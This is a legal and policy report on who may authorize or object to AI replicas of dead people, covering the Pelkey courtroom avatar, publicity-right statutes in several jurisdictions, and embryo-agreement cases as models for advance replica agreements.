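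A legal system can set different defaults for different kinds of replica. The argument for opt-in is strongest for public and commercial replicas, which present new words to people who cannot easily check them. It is weaker for a private text replica that a widow makes from messages her husband sent her. In that case, a relative's honest judgment might reasonably be enough, provided nobody later presents the replica's words as his.

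### Christopher Pelkey's avatar

A relative can be close to the dead person, sincere and quite possibly right, and still cause trouble by writing the dead person's words for them. The clearest example so far is the avatar of Christopher Pelkey shown in an Arizona court. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, in November 2021, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. According to The Copper Courier, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled before the sentencing with what to say to the court, and had the idea of letting her brother speak for himself.

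Wales wrote the script herself. She told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had meant to sway the judge and that victims' families should have every opportunity to convey who a person was. According to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*, her lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, hesitated at first because she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court, but after watching the video she felt the court should see it.

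By the hearing on May 1, 2025, the court already had plenty of material about Pelkey. *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (Martinson, 2025) counted nearly 50 written statements and ten speakers. In the video, the avatar said it was an AI recreation, then told Horcasitas that in another life the two men could have been friends and that it believed "in God who forgives".

Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes Judge Todd Lang as saying "I loved that AI" and calling Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" genuine. Lang also said, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." Wales had left any such request out of the script, and the judge took the omission as a fact about her brother. He then imposed ten and a half years, the maximum available and more than the nine that prosecutors had asked for.

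Horcasitas appealed, arguing that the video had made his sentencing unfair because a lifelike recreation gave invented statements an authority they didn't deserve. The state and Pelkey's family answered that the video was clearly credited as his sister's work, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state also argued that the video was reliable, since Pelkey and his sister had been close and the script matched something he had written himself, which his brother read out in court.

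On September 30, 2026, in *State v. Horcasitas*, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. Because Horcasitas had not objected at the original hearing, the judges could intervene only for fundamental error, which they found. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that the court accepted the video's real footage of Pelkey, the victim, but not the synthetic part, which presented what his sister imagined as though it came from him. In passages quoted by Bot Mutiny, the judges wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and his own voice, and that "[n]o disclaimer could cure that error."

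The appeal was about fairness to Horcasitas, so the ruling doesn't settle whether Pelkey would have wanted an avatar or who could have permitted one on his behalf. It also doesn't stop a family from making such a video for themselves. Even if Pelkey had signed a consent, the court would probably still have overturned the sentence, because the words would still have been his sister's.

The judges' point about distance is useful to families. When Wales says that her brother would have forgiven the man who shot him, listeners know they are hearing a sister's opinion and can ask how she knows, which the video made harder to do. Wales told Gault she is prepared to read the same script aloud at the new hearing. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." She may well be right about his sentiment, and this time the court will hear it as her account of him.

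In a dispute over a replica, a daughter who says "Dad would have wanted this" should say it in her own name and explain why she thinks so, because her brother can argue with her in a way he can't argue with an AI-generated video of their father saying it.

### Why a replica cannot consent for the person

Someone will eventually ask the replica itself, but its answer isn't the dead person's consent. A son who has built a replica of his mother might type, "Do you mind that I made you?" and get a warm reply saying she is glad, which he may find very persuasive.

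One reason is that the reply depends on choices other people made. Pelkey's avatar told the court that the video was "a true representation" of who he was, but Wales had written that line. A generative replica has no script, but its maker still shapes the answers, as Ahmad did with his father's bot. The wording of the question also affects the answer. If the son asked, "Aren't you angry that I did this without asking you?", he might well get an apology for the anger or an angry reply, and his mother would have had no part in either.

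An AI model's prediction of what a dead woman wanted could perhaps serve as evidence, even if the model can't consent for her. A model that has processed forty years of her messages might predict her views more accurately than her grieving children can, and an inheritance wouldn't bias its predictions. But if the prediction rests on something she wrote, the family can read that and judge it for themselves. If it rests on her general style and opinions, it is another inference from character that is more fluent and harder to question.

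Even a perfect prediction that the dead person would have agreed to a replica would not be enough to authorize one. Consent is something a person does, and until they do it they can still decline. A neighbor may know for certain that a man would sell his car for $5,000, but that doesn't entitle the neighbor to leave the money and take the car. Asking the replica for permission doesn't solve the problem either, because someone would have to build it first.

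## Who holds the legal right to a dead person's voice and likeness

When a family can't agree on what the dead person wanted, a lawyer will probably ask who now holds the rights to that person's voice and likeness. In the United States, the *right of publicity* lets its holder control certain uses of a person's name, voice and likeness. It comes mostly from state law. In some states it continues after death, and the person who then holds it may never have thought about replicas.

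### How to find the right-holder

To decide whether a right of publicity survived a person's death, courts usually apply the law of the person's *domicile*, the place they treated as their permanent home. Marilyn Monroe died in Los Angeles in 1962, but her executors maintained that her domicile was New York, which spared the estate some California taxes. Decades later, the company that claimed her rights sought to rely on California law. In *Milton H. Greene Archives v. Marilyn Monroe LLC* (2012), a federal appeals court ruled that the company was bound by the executors' position. New York did not then recognize a right of publicity after death, so the company had no such right to enforce.

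A few states, including Indiana, apply their own statutes to uses within their borders no matter where the person lived. A national advertising campaign may therefore have to satisfy more than one law.

The right still exists only if the law of the domicile continues it after death and covers the person who died, and the term hasn't run out. Even then, the person may have sold or assigned it while alive. The California and New York statutes both leave such contracts in force, so the heirs inherit only what the person kept. These contracts also cause disputes, as in the litigation over Peter Cushing's posthumous appearance in a *Star Wars* film, and California's AB 2602 makes some vague ones unenforceable.

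The next documents to check are the will and any trust. Few wills mention a voice or a face, but many leave "the rest of my estate" to somebody. In California and New York, that residuary clause also passes on the right of publicity. A woman who leaves her house to her daughter and everything else to her brother therefore gives him control of her voice, probably without either of them knowing.

Some people decide before they die who will hold these rights. The actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, left the rights in his name and likeness to a charitable foundation and restricted their commercial use for 25 years. His daughter Zelda therefore did not hold the legal right when strangers began sending her AI videos of him in 2025, and she publicly asked them to stop.

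If there is no contract, will or trust, the right goes to the heirs that the law names. New York uses its ordinary inheritance rules to identify them, while California has a special list of heirs for this right.

### Whom California protects, and from what

California Civil Code section 3344.1 (current text reproduced by Counsel Stack) protects a "deceased personality", meaning someone whose name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness had commercial value at death or gained it because of the death. This applies even if the person never sold anything. Most people would not qualify, but a character actor usually would, and a schoolteacher whose murder made national news might if her face can now sell books.

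California's protection lasts for 70 years after death and covers people who died before the state had such a law. The older part of the statute concerns products and advertising. Anyone who uses a dead person's identity to sell something without the right-holder's consent owes $750 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, plus any further profits from the use. Plays, books, films and songs are generally exempt.

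That exemption left film-makers free to cast the dead. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gave the example of James Dean, whom a film's producers cast in 2019 as a computer-generated replica, 64 years after his death. In September 2024 California narrowed the exemption by enacting AB 1836. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024), anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" a digital replica of a deceased personality in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording needs the right-holder's consent. Without it they owe at least $10,000. (The new rule no longer helps Dean's heirs, since the 70 years after his death ran out in 2025.)

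The statute defines a "digital replica" more narrowly than this report defines an AI replica. A digital replica must be a highly realistic computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as the person's voice or visual likeness. It must also show either a performance the person never gave or a real performance whose fundamental character has been changed. A chatbot that only produces text is not a digital replica, however well it imitates someone's manner.

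No consent is necessary for a digital replica that appears:

- in news, public affairs or sports coverage;
- in comment, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody;
- in a documentary, historical or biographical portrayal, even a partly fictional one, unless its maker intends people to take it for an authentic recording and they do;
- only fleetingly or incidentally;
- in an advertisement for any of these works.

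These exceptions would matter in a family dispute over a public avatar. If California's law had governed Jim Acosta's interview with the avatar of Joaquin Oliver, and a relative who objected had held the rights, the news exception would probably still have protected Acosta.

AB 1836 also left in place an older provision that limits liability to acts involving products, merchandise, advertising and sales. A studio could argue that this provision cancels most of what the new rule added, though a court would probably answer that the legislature meant the new rule to have some effect.

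Under California law, right-holders cannot recover damages for uses that occurred before they registered their claim with the Secretary of State, who posts the claims online. A family that registers only after seeing the trailer for an unauthorized film may be unable to claim for earlier uses. Registration doesn't settle who holds the right. Anyone claiming to be a successor can file, so a widow and her stepson could both appear in the registry.

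### Counting the heirs' shares

When a Californian dies without having transferred the right, a surviving spouse takes all of it if there are no children or grandchildren. Otherwise the spouse takes half, and the children divide the other half. If there is no spouse, the children take everything, and the children of a dead child take that child's share. Parents inherit only if the person left no spouse, children or grandchildren. If there are no parents either, the right ends.

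Brothers, sisters, unmarried partners and friends are not on the list. A fiancé in Joshua Barbeau's position, or a sister in Stacey Wales's, would need a will or a contract to hold any share of the right.

The people who exercise the right must together hold more than half of it. Suppose a man's widow and his only child, a daughter, disagree about a replica of him. If his voice had commercial value and he left no will, each woman holds 50% of the right, so neither can license his voice to an audiobook company without the other.

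A second child changes the balance in the widow's favor. She still has 50% and each child has 25%, so she and either child together hold 75% and can act. The two children together have only 50%, which lets them block their mother but not outvote her. The same would be true of five children.

Suppose a man dies leaving no spouse. He had three children, Ana, Ben and Carl, but Carl died before him and left three children of his own. Each branch of the family holds one third of the rights. Ana's third is too small for her to act alone, but she and Ben together hold two thirds and can act without Carl's children. If Ben refuses, Ana needs the support of Carl's branch.

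Under the statute, Carl's three children can exercise his one-third share only by majority. If two of them side with Ana, she again has 67%, even if the third objects. If Carl had left only two children, both would have to agree, so either could prevent Ana from counting that share.

The rule about branches matters more when there is a widow. Suppose she has one living child, and a dead child left two children. She holds 50%, the living child 25%, and each grandchild 12.5%. If the grandchildren could act separately, one grandchild's support would bring her to 62.5%. But one of two grandchildren isn't a majority of the branch, so she stays at 50%, which isn't enough to act.

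A deadlock resembles a veto because no one can give valid consent, but that veto may be hard to enforce. If the widow lets the audiobook company use the voice anyway, her daughter still holds only half of the right and may need more than half to enforce it. The daughter could argue that the California statute entitles any "injured" person to damages and that she is one. That argument is weaker in New York because section 50-f applies the more-than-half threshold to enforcement as well as consent.

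### New York after the 2025 amendment

Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F* gives the New York statute as amended on December 11, 2025. The statute protects people who were domiciled in New York when they died, and the protection lasts for 40 years after death. It took effect in May 2021 and applies only to deaths from then on, so it does not cover Monroe.

New York's definition of a "deceased personality" also depends on commercial value, but its digital-replica rule protects only a "deceased performer", someone who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. A famous chef's heirs can object to the use of his face on a frying pan, but they can't use the digital-replica rule to stop a film from including a replica of him.

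Before the amendment, that rule applied to a replica only in a live musical performance or as a fictional character in a scripted work, and only if it was likely to deceive the public into thinking the right-holder had authorized it. The amended rule, which the law firm MSK describes as an expansion of the prohibitions, covers audiovisual works, sound recordings and live musical performances if the user knew that they were using a digital replica and that the right-holder hadn't authorized it. A conspicuous disclaimer used to be enough to avoid liability but no longer is.

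The exceptions remain generous. Without consent, a film can use a digital replica to portray a dead singer as herself, with some fictionalization, but a concert promoter can't put the replica on stage. Bigman, in *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment*, calls the New York statute relatively moderate compared with the bills before Congress.

In New York, heirs must together hold at least 51% of the right of publicity to act on it. This is slightly more than California requires, though the difference will seldom matter. The states may differ more in how they divide the right among heirs. When a New Yorker dies without a will and leaves a spouse and children, the spouse takes the first $50,000 of the estate and half of the rest. The widow of a little-known session musician may therefore inherit everything, including the right of publicity, and need nobody's agreement.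 In a larger estate, she and her daughter may each end up with half of the right, so neither could act alone.

New York also gives an outvoted heir some protection. Those who hold the 51% must share the proceeds proportionally and act in good faith towards the other holders. A brother who outvotes his sister and licenses their father's voice to his own company for a dollar would probably breach that duty. It is much less clear that he would breach it by licensing the voice at a good price to a company she considers vulgar.

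### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would add a national right over digital replicas. Donaldson (2026) reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on June 18, 2026. On September 30, Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor in a dispute with Senator Marsha Blackburn over how to regulate AI, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

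Any later bill may well start from the terms of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). In the version that the committee sent to the full Senate, the right covers everyone, whether or not their voice or face was ever worth money. It passes by will or under the ordinary inheritance rules. A license must be in writing and include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.

The right lasts ten years after death. The holder can then renew it for five years at a time, up to a limit of 70 years, but only by showing authorized public use of the person's voice or likeness in the previous two years. A record or film still on sale counts as public use, so renewal would be easy for a singer's family but probably difficult for a nurse's. If the nurse's family kept her voice private because they thought she would have wanted that, they would lose the right after ten years, while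 a family that licensed it for advertisements could keep renewing.

The bill has no voting rule for heirs who disagree, though legislators could add one in a sentence. It gives the right to authorize a replica to "each individual or right holder". On one reading, any heir could license a replica over the others' objections, so neither the widow nor the daughter would have a veto. Alternatively, a court might apply the state's rules for co-owned property.

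| | California section 3344.1 | New York section 50-f | NO FAKES Act (not law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | People whose identity has commercial value | The same, but only professional performers under the digital-replica rule | Everyone |
| Time after death | 70 years | 40 years | 10 years, renewable up to 70 with public use |
| Heirs who can act | Those with more than half | Those with at least 51% | No rule |
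| Digital replicas covered | In expressive audiovisual works and sound recordings | In audiovisual works, sound recordings and live music | Those made available to the public |

### Why a private family replica may escape these laws

Suppose a retired bus driver in Fresno dies, and his son pays for a phone app that imitates his father in text messages. The driver's widow, who is the son's stepmother, wants it stopped. She would hold half of any right of publicity, but there probably isn't one, because nobody would have paid to put her husband's face on a product and so he was not a "deceased personality". Even if he had been, a text chatbot isn't a digital replica, because it doesn't reproduce his voice or appearance.

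Adding his voice would make no difference in California, because his voice had no commercial value either. The NO FAKES Act would cover him, but its main liability rule concerns replicas that someone makes available to the public, so the widow could not use it against a replica on her stepson's phone. If the stepson posted clips of the replica on social media, someone who held the right could demand their removal.

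Her claim against the company might be no stronger. The bill would also cover services designed mainly to produce unauthorized digital replicas of "a specifically identified individual," but an app that any customer can use to imitate any relative doesn't obviously fit that description.

The widow's lawyer could also argue that the father's identity has commercial value because he died, since the app company charges the son $20 a month to talk to a replica of him. California's definition doesn't plainly exclude this argument. But a court would probably resist it, because almost everybody has some relative who would pay to hear from them again, and the commercial-value requirement would then exclude almost no one.

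In California, a famous person's family may need the right-holders' consent even to make a private replica. The state's digital-replica rule applies to anyone who "produces" a replica, as well as anyone who distributes one, so it could cover a film star's son who makes private recordings in his mother's cloned voice. He could argue that the provision limiting liability to products and sales protects him.

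For most families, then, identifying the right-holder establishes who can license the dead person's voice or likeness for an advertisement, a film or a song. A son who wants to talk privately to a replica of his father rarely needs the right-holder's permission, and the right-holder's refusal usually can't stop him. Ownership of the right matters mainly for public use, and even there American statutes mostly protect identities that already had commercial value.

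### France and Germany

Some legal systems start from the respect owed to the dead and their families. French courts hold that the right over one's own image ends at death, but they let close relatives sue for an injury of their own. The idea goes back at least to an 1858 case about a drawing of the actress Rachel on her deathbed, which was based on a photograph and put on sale. Her sister sued, and a Paris court ordered the drawings seized. It held that nobody could publish an image of a person on their deathbed without the family's consent, however famous the person had been.

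In France, relatives can oppose the use of a dead person's image if it harms them personally by attacking the person's memory or the respect due to the dead. They don't need to have inherited anything, and whether the image has commercial value doesn't matter. France's highest civil court applied this principle in 2010, after a magazine printed a photograph of Ilan Halimi taken while the gang that murdered him held him captive.

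A daughter who objected to a replica of her father could therefore sue regardless of how the shares were divided, but she would have to show more than dislike. Her case would be strong if the replica insulted her mother in his voice, and much weaker if it was gentle and her brother used it in private.

German law separates commercial rights in a person's identity from the protection of their dignity. In a 1999 case over merchandise bearing Marlene Dietrich's name and picture, the Federal Court of Justice held that the commercial rights pass to the heirs, who must use them in line with the dead person's express or presumed wishes. The court later limited these rights to ten years after death. Protection of dignity can last longer and fades as memory of the person fades. Those the dead person chose, or close relatives, may enforce it.

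Germany also has an older statute on pictures. For ten years after a death, anyone who distributes or publicly displays the person's picture generally needs the consent of the surviving spouse or civil partner and the children, or of the parents if there is no spouse, partner or child. The statute is usually read as requiring all of them to agree. If a widow and one of her three children wanted to publish a video, either of the other two children could stop them, whereas in California the widow and the one child could license it over the others' objections. The German statute wouldn't prevent the family from watching the video at home.

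### Qiao Renliang and Chinese law

Under article 994 of China's Civil Code, a dead person's spouse, children and parents can seek to hold someone liable for infringing the person's name, likeness, reputation, honor, privacy or remains. Other close relatives can do so only if there is no spouse or child and the parents have died. The article doesn't require the dead person's identity to have had commercial value.

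Qiao Renliang's father could rely on this law when he objected to the fans' avatar of his son, which began circulating in early 2024, more than seven years after the singer's death. Article 994 lists likeness separately from reputation, so he had a serious argument even if the avatar was affectionate and did nothing to damage Qiao's reputation. As a parent, he could also bring a claim on his own, even if Qiao's mother disagreed.

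The same feature makes article 994 less useful when relatives disagree. If Qiao's mother had asked for the avatar and his father had objected, both would have had standing to sue. The article specifies who can sue over an infringement, but not whose permission prevents one. The father might therefore still sue a company that relied on the mother's consent.

Article 994 could also support a claim over a private replica. The Civil Code forbids making or publishing a living person's likeness without consent, and it protects voices in a similar way. A court could apply the same approach to the dead. It would then have to decide whether a widow infringes her husband's likeness by making a video of him only for herself, as a way of mourning.

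The Cyberspace Administration of China has since proposed rules for "digital virtual humans". It released the draft on April 3, 2026, in response to the misuse of people's names, images and reputations, according to CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026). China Daily's *draft rules to regulate digital human services* reports that the draft would require explicit consent to use a person's likeness or voice. People could also have their personal information deleted by withdrawing consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026).

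Consultation on the draft rules ended on May 6. In an August commentary, *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (陈, 2026), the Nankai University law professor Chen Bing was still urging the authorities to bring them into force. No final text had appeared by early December.

A consent rule works best for the living, because a dead singer can't agree to anything. Someone would have to agree on his behalf, and his relatives could disagree about that too. The draft's rules on children might affect families more directly. China Daily reports that the draft would ban providing minors with virtual intimate relationships, including virtual family members. On its face, that could prevent a company from offering a ten-year-old a replica of her dead father, even if her mother and all her grandparents wanted it.

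A separate set of Chinese rules did take effect on July 15, 2026, covering AI services that imitate human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. 郭 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, reports that providers must not encourage emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. A replica of a dead parent could plausibly count as such a service. But the duties 郭 reports protect the user, and none gives an objecting brother a say.

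### Whether the people who inherit the money should judge dignity

The arguments for letting heirs protect a dead person's dignity are mostly practical. A film company can find the heirs, get an answer and rely on it. Heirs are often the dead person's closest family, and anyone who distrusts their family can name someone else in a will. Heirs also have a financial reason to refuse a shoddy or offensive replica, since it may destroy the value of what they inherited.

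These reasons are strongest soon after a death, in a family that gets along, and weaken as the right changes hands. Monroe left most of what remained of her estate to her acting teacher, Lee Strasberg. When he died, control passed to Anna Strasberg, whom he had married several years after Monroe's death, and she later sold most of it to a licensing company. Each transfer made sense as a transfer of property, but together they left decisions about what was fitting for Monroe to people whose business was licensing her image.

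The shares also poorly reflect who knew the person or who will suffer. Under California's list, a husband who moved out ten years ago but never divorced keeps his half, while the woman his wife lived with for those ten years gets nothing. The American statutes also don't require the majority to consider what the dead person wanted, unless a will or contract binds them. In California, those with more than half act for the benefit of all the heirs, and in New York they owe good faith to the other holders. The German rule in the Dietrich case is better on this point, because an heir who knows that his mother hated advertising can't simply weigh her feelings against the fee.

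Letting relatives judge dignity can also restrict free expression, because a relative with a veto can block unwelcome truths as easily as lies. In 1971 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a ban on Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto* that the adopted son of the dead actor Gustaf Gründgens had sought. The novel's main character, an actor who prospers under the Nazis, closely resembled Gründgens.

It would be more sensible to separate the right to license a replica from the right to object to one. Heirs could keep the income and the power to license commercial replicas, within any limits the dead person set. A partner, child or parent could still challenge a replica that degrades or misrepresents the person, even if they inherited nothing, but they would have to persuade someone other than the heirs. They should keep that right even after the publicity rights are sold. If a son sells his dead mother's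 voice to a company, for example, her daughter may still have reasons to object to how the company uses it.

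## Enforcing what was agreed in advance

A family can avoid some of these disputes by making an agreement while everyone is alive. A husband and wife might agree that each may keep a private replica of the other, or a father might promise his daughter that nobody will ever make one of him. Under the contract approach, a court holds people to such an agreement even if one of them later regrets it. In the embryo disputes, both sides had usually signed a document.

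### Three embryo agreements that courts enforced

The leading decision is the New York Court of Appeals' *Kass v. Kass* (1998). Maureen and Steven Kass had spent more than $75,000 on fertility treatment, and she had gone through five egg retrievals without having a child. In May 1993, before the last attempt, they signed four hospital consent forms and initialed an option that let the hospital use their frozen embryos for research if they were "unable to make a decision" about them. The attempt failed, and they decided to divorce. Less than four weeks after signing the forms, they signed a short divorce agreement, typed by Maureen, that left the fate of the five remaining embryos to the consent form. Three weeks later she wrote to the hospital to oppose the embryos' release, then sued for them, saying they were her only chance of genetic motherhood.

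The court let the hospital have the embryos for research. It held that agreements between progenitors are generally binding, because the couple should make such a personal choice, not a judge. An advance agreement would also have little point if it held only while both people still agreed. Maureen argued that the forms left the decision to a judge because, under one sentence about divorce, the couple would determine ownership in a property settlement and the hospital would follow a court's order. The court thought that sentence was there to protect the hospital from lawsuits, and that the forms as a whole, with their constant "we" and "our", called for a joint decision. It added that public policy or significantly changed circumstances could make an agreement unenforceable, but Maureen had argued neither.

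Jessica Bilbao and Timothy Goodwin, the couple in the Supreme Court of Connecticut's *Bilbao v. Goodwin* (2019), had a child through fertility treatment and stored their remaining embryos. Their storage form asked whether, if they divorced, the embryos should go to her, to him or to someone else, or be discarded by the clinic. They ticked and initialed the box for discarding them. When they divorced, Bilbao wanted to follow the form, but Goodwin had changed his mind. He wanted to keep the embryos in case they got back together, or else donate them.

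The trial judge called the form little more than a "check the box questionnaire" and found no *consideration*, meaning something each side gives or promises in return for the other's promise. The Supreme Court disagreed because each spouse had promised to contribute eggs or sperm on the terms in the form, and the clinic had promised storage in return for knowing what to do later. The checkboxes didn't matter, since many important legal documents have them. But the court limited its ruling to agreements that would not lead to the birth of a child.

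In *Szafranski v. Dunston* (2015), the Illinois Appellate Court enforced an agreement that a couple had made over the phone. Karla Dunston learned in March 2010 that she had lymphoma and that chemotherapy would probably leave her infertile. She called Jacob Szafranski, whom she had been dating for a few months, to ask whether he would provide sperm to make embryos with her, and he agreed. The next day they signed a 21-page hospital form under which nobody could use the embryos "without the consent of both partners". A lawyer then drafted a co-parenting agreement, which they never signed. Szafranski ended the relationship in May and later sued to stop Dunston from using the three embryos.

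Two of the three judges ruled for Dunston. Szafranski argued that agreeing to create embryos was not the same as agreeing to their use at some unknown future time. The majority answered that a future child was the whole purpose of the phone call, and that Szafranski had admitted the idea of limiting her use "never crossed [his] mind". They read the hospital form as limiting what the hospital could do by itself, which left the couple free to make their own arrangement.

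If a dying man helps his wife build a replica of himself and neither mentions limits, a court that followed the Illinois majority might infer that she can use it for its obvious purpose, talking to him at home. It would be a stretch to infer that she can put it in an advertisement.

### The case for holding people to their word

In 1990, the law professor John Robertson argued for enforcing embryo agreements, and the New York judges cited his work in *Kass*. He thought reproductive freedom includes the freedom to commit oneself in advance. A woman deciding whether to go through egg retrieval needs to know what will happen to the embryos if her marriage ends, and she can't plan around an agreement her husband can cancel at will. Refusing to enforce it would protect his freedom to change his mind, but it would take away something she had relied on.

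The argument applies well to some replicas. Suppose a dying woman records forty hours of stories because her husband promises that only their family will ever use the replica made from them. She can't take the recordings back once she is dead. If he later sells public access to the replica, he deserves little sympathy for changing his mind.

The timing of these promises also gives some reason to enforce them. When a healthy couple make promises about replicas of each other, neither knows who will die first, so each has a reason to choose terms they could accept both as the person replicated and as the survivor. That reason is gone after a death, when everyone knows which rule would suit them.

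### Forms people sign without much thought

Enforcing these agreements assumes that people mean what they sign. Forman, in *Embryo Disposition, Divorce & Family Law Contracting*, argues that clinic forms are poor evidence of a couple's intentions. The forms bury the choice about what happens to the embryos after a divorce among pages of medical information, and clinics present them when patients are in no emotional state to plan for a separation. People also often change their minds about their embryos, depending particularly on whether the treatment works. Provencher (2020), in *Family Law—States Should Create a Heightened Standard of Review for Contracts*, adds that couples often don't understand which rights they are giving up.

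Even judges can disagree about what a form means. Pryor's *What to Expect When Contracting for Embryos* describes an Arizona couple's dispute over their embryos. An appeals court thought the couple's form let a judge decide between them, and it awarded the embryos to the ex-wife, who could no longer have biological children. In 2020 the state's supreme court read the same form as allowing only donation.

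The strongest example of a bad form is in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *A.Z. v. B.Z.* (2000). Between 1988 and 1991, a husband and wife signed seven consent forms at a fertility clinic. He was present when she completed the first, which gave her the embryos for implantation if they separated. He signed the other six blank, and she filled in much the same words afterwards. The treatment produced twin daughters in 1992. Three years later she had another embryo implanted without telling him, and he found out from a notice from his insurance company. The marriage broke down, and he asked a court to stop her from using the last four embryos.

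The court ruled for him. It doubted that a form meant mainly to guide the clinic was also a binding agreement between the spouses. The form had no time limit, and she was trying to enforce it four years later, after their relationship had completely changed. The form mentioned separation but not divorce. Since he had signed it blank, the court couldn't conclude that it recorded what he wanted.

The judges also said that they would not have enforced even a clear agreement if it made someone a parent against their will. They pointed out that Massachusetts had abolished lawsuits for breaking a promise to marry, and that a mother there could not bind herself to give up a baby until the fourth day after the birth. In their view, people should be free to reconsider a promise to enter a family relationship.

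### How far the objections reach

Poor forms are a reason to write better ones. Forman herself wants courts to enforce embryo agreements if the couple made them with safeguards like those the law often requires for premarital agreements. Provencher wants judges to check clinic contracts more strictly than ordinary ones, and to weigh the two sides' interests if a contract fails. But stricter checks may leave a family that writes down its wishes without a lawyer with nothing it can enforce.

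The usual reply to the objection that people's lives change is that a couple can change their agreement together. The Supreme Court of Connecticut thought this gave people enough flexibility without letting one person undo what the other had relied on. But after one of them dies, the other can't get the second signature, and a widow may have to live with terms that her husband would gladly have relaxed. A replica agreement therefore has to cover changes after a death, which most couples storing embryos could leave for later.

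Whether a court should enforce a promise about an intimate matter depends largely on what enforcement would make someone do. In *Kass* and *Bilbao*, enforcing the agreement meant that nobody had a child. In *A.Z.*, it could have made a man a father against his will. Szafranski did face that prospect, which is why the decision in his case is harder to defend than those in *Kass* and *Bilbao*. Promising to leave a replica alone differs in a similar way from promising to keep interacting with one. A court can reasonably hold a son to his promise not to publish a replica of his mother, but it shouldn't make a widow keep talking to her husband's replica every evening because she once promised him she would.

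### Who is bound by a replica company's form

An embryo agreement can settle a dispute because both people fighting over the embryos agreed to it. A replica company's form is usually an agreement between the customer and the company. If a widow signs up and her stepdaughter objects, the stepdaughter has not agreed to anything.

A contract can generally benefit people who aren't party to it, but it can't impose duties on them. When a widow ticks a box confirming that she has the right to upload her husband's messages, she may be liable to the company if that is false. But ticking the box doesn't supply her husband's consent or give up any claim his daughter may have.

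In Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's hypothetical case, Henry's prepaid contract might oblige the company to keep his replica running, but it doesn't oblige his children to receive its emails. If the contract allowed Henry to cancel, his executor could probably cancel for him. Whatever the company owes Henry, it could keep the replica available but stop contacting Simon.

Relatives who inherit the rights in a dead man's voice take those rights subject to any license he granted. Such a license limits what an heir can do with the voice, but it doesn't oblige her to use a replica.

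For an agreement to bind a relative personally, the relative needs to sign it and, in American law, usually has to get something in return. For example, a father could give his daughter his recordings in exchange for her promise to keep any replica private. If she just gives him her word at his bedside, she may well have a moral duty to keep it, but her brother would find the promise hard to enforce.

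A contract also works differently from a will or a bare instruction, such as a letter that reads "please don't let anyone turn me into a chatbot".

| | Contract | Will | Bare instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | People who exchange promises | One person | One person |
| Who can change it before the death | The parties together, unless its terms allow otherwise | The person alone | The person alone |
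| What it does after the death | Can bind the estate and the surviving parties | Passes on property, sometimes with conditions | Shows what the person wanted |
| Who can enforce it | The other parties or the executor | The executor or the people who inherit | Usually nobody, unless a statute gives it legal force |

If the family respects such a letter, no one needs to go to court, and a judge may consider it when applying some other rule. But a letter alone is not a reliable way to give a particular relative the power to stop a replica.

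### When California refuses to enforce a vague clause

Performers' contracts sometimes contain clauses granting rights in "all media now known or later invented". A studio could read such a clause as permission to replace an actor with a replica. California's AB 2602, which took effect at the start of 2025, makes a replica clause in a contract for someone's personal or professional services unenforceable if three conditions all hold:

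- The clause allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of how the other side intends to use the replica.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms set out clearly in a document the person signed, nor a union whose collective agreement covers digital replicas.

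If the replica clause is unenforceable, the rest of the contract still applies. The law covers new replica performances recorded from 2025 onward, even if the person signed the contract before then. A missing description doesn't invalidate the clause if the use fits the contract's terms and the basic character of the original performance.

Suppose an actor with no lawyer or union signs a contract that lets a producer use a replica of her "for any purpose". Under AB 2602, the producer can't rely on that clause to put her replica in the sequel. The same wording could be enforceable if her lawyer had negotiated the replica rights and she had signed clear commercial terms. The law therefore protects people from signing away these rights by accident, but a well-advised person can still agree to almost any use.

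How the law applies after a death is less clear. A studio could argue that a dead actor would not "otherwise" have done the work in person, so the first condition isn't met. The actor's heirs could answer that the legislature was concerned with replacing performers, and that dead performers are the easiest to replace. Either way, AB 2602 doesn't help much with ordinary family replicas, because a father who uploads his voice for his children isn't working for the company that stores it.

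### The agreement over Peter Cushing

Peter Cushing, who played Grand Moff Tarkin in the first *Star Wars* film, was terminally ill by 1993. Tyburn Film Productions, whose senior executive Kevin Francis had known him for years, wanted him for a television film, *A Heritage of Horror*. Because Cushing might not live to finish it, he and his production company signed a letter on August 2, 1993 covering what Tyburn could do without him.

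The Court of Appeal's *Lunak Heavy Industries (UK) Limited & Anor v Tyburn Film Productions Limited* (2025) sets out the terms of Cushing's agreement to appear in a film for Tyburn. Tyburn could complete his performance with doubles, old footage, computer-generated imagery or any technique invented later. If the film was never finished, Cushing and his company promised not to let anyone reproduce him in another film or program without Tyburn's written consent, which Tyburn could refuse for any reason. Cushing also promised to make arrangements to bind his executors.

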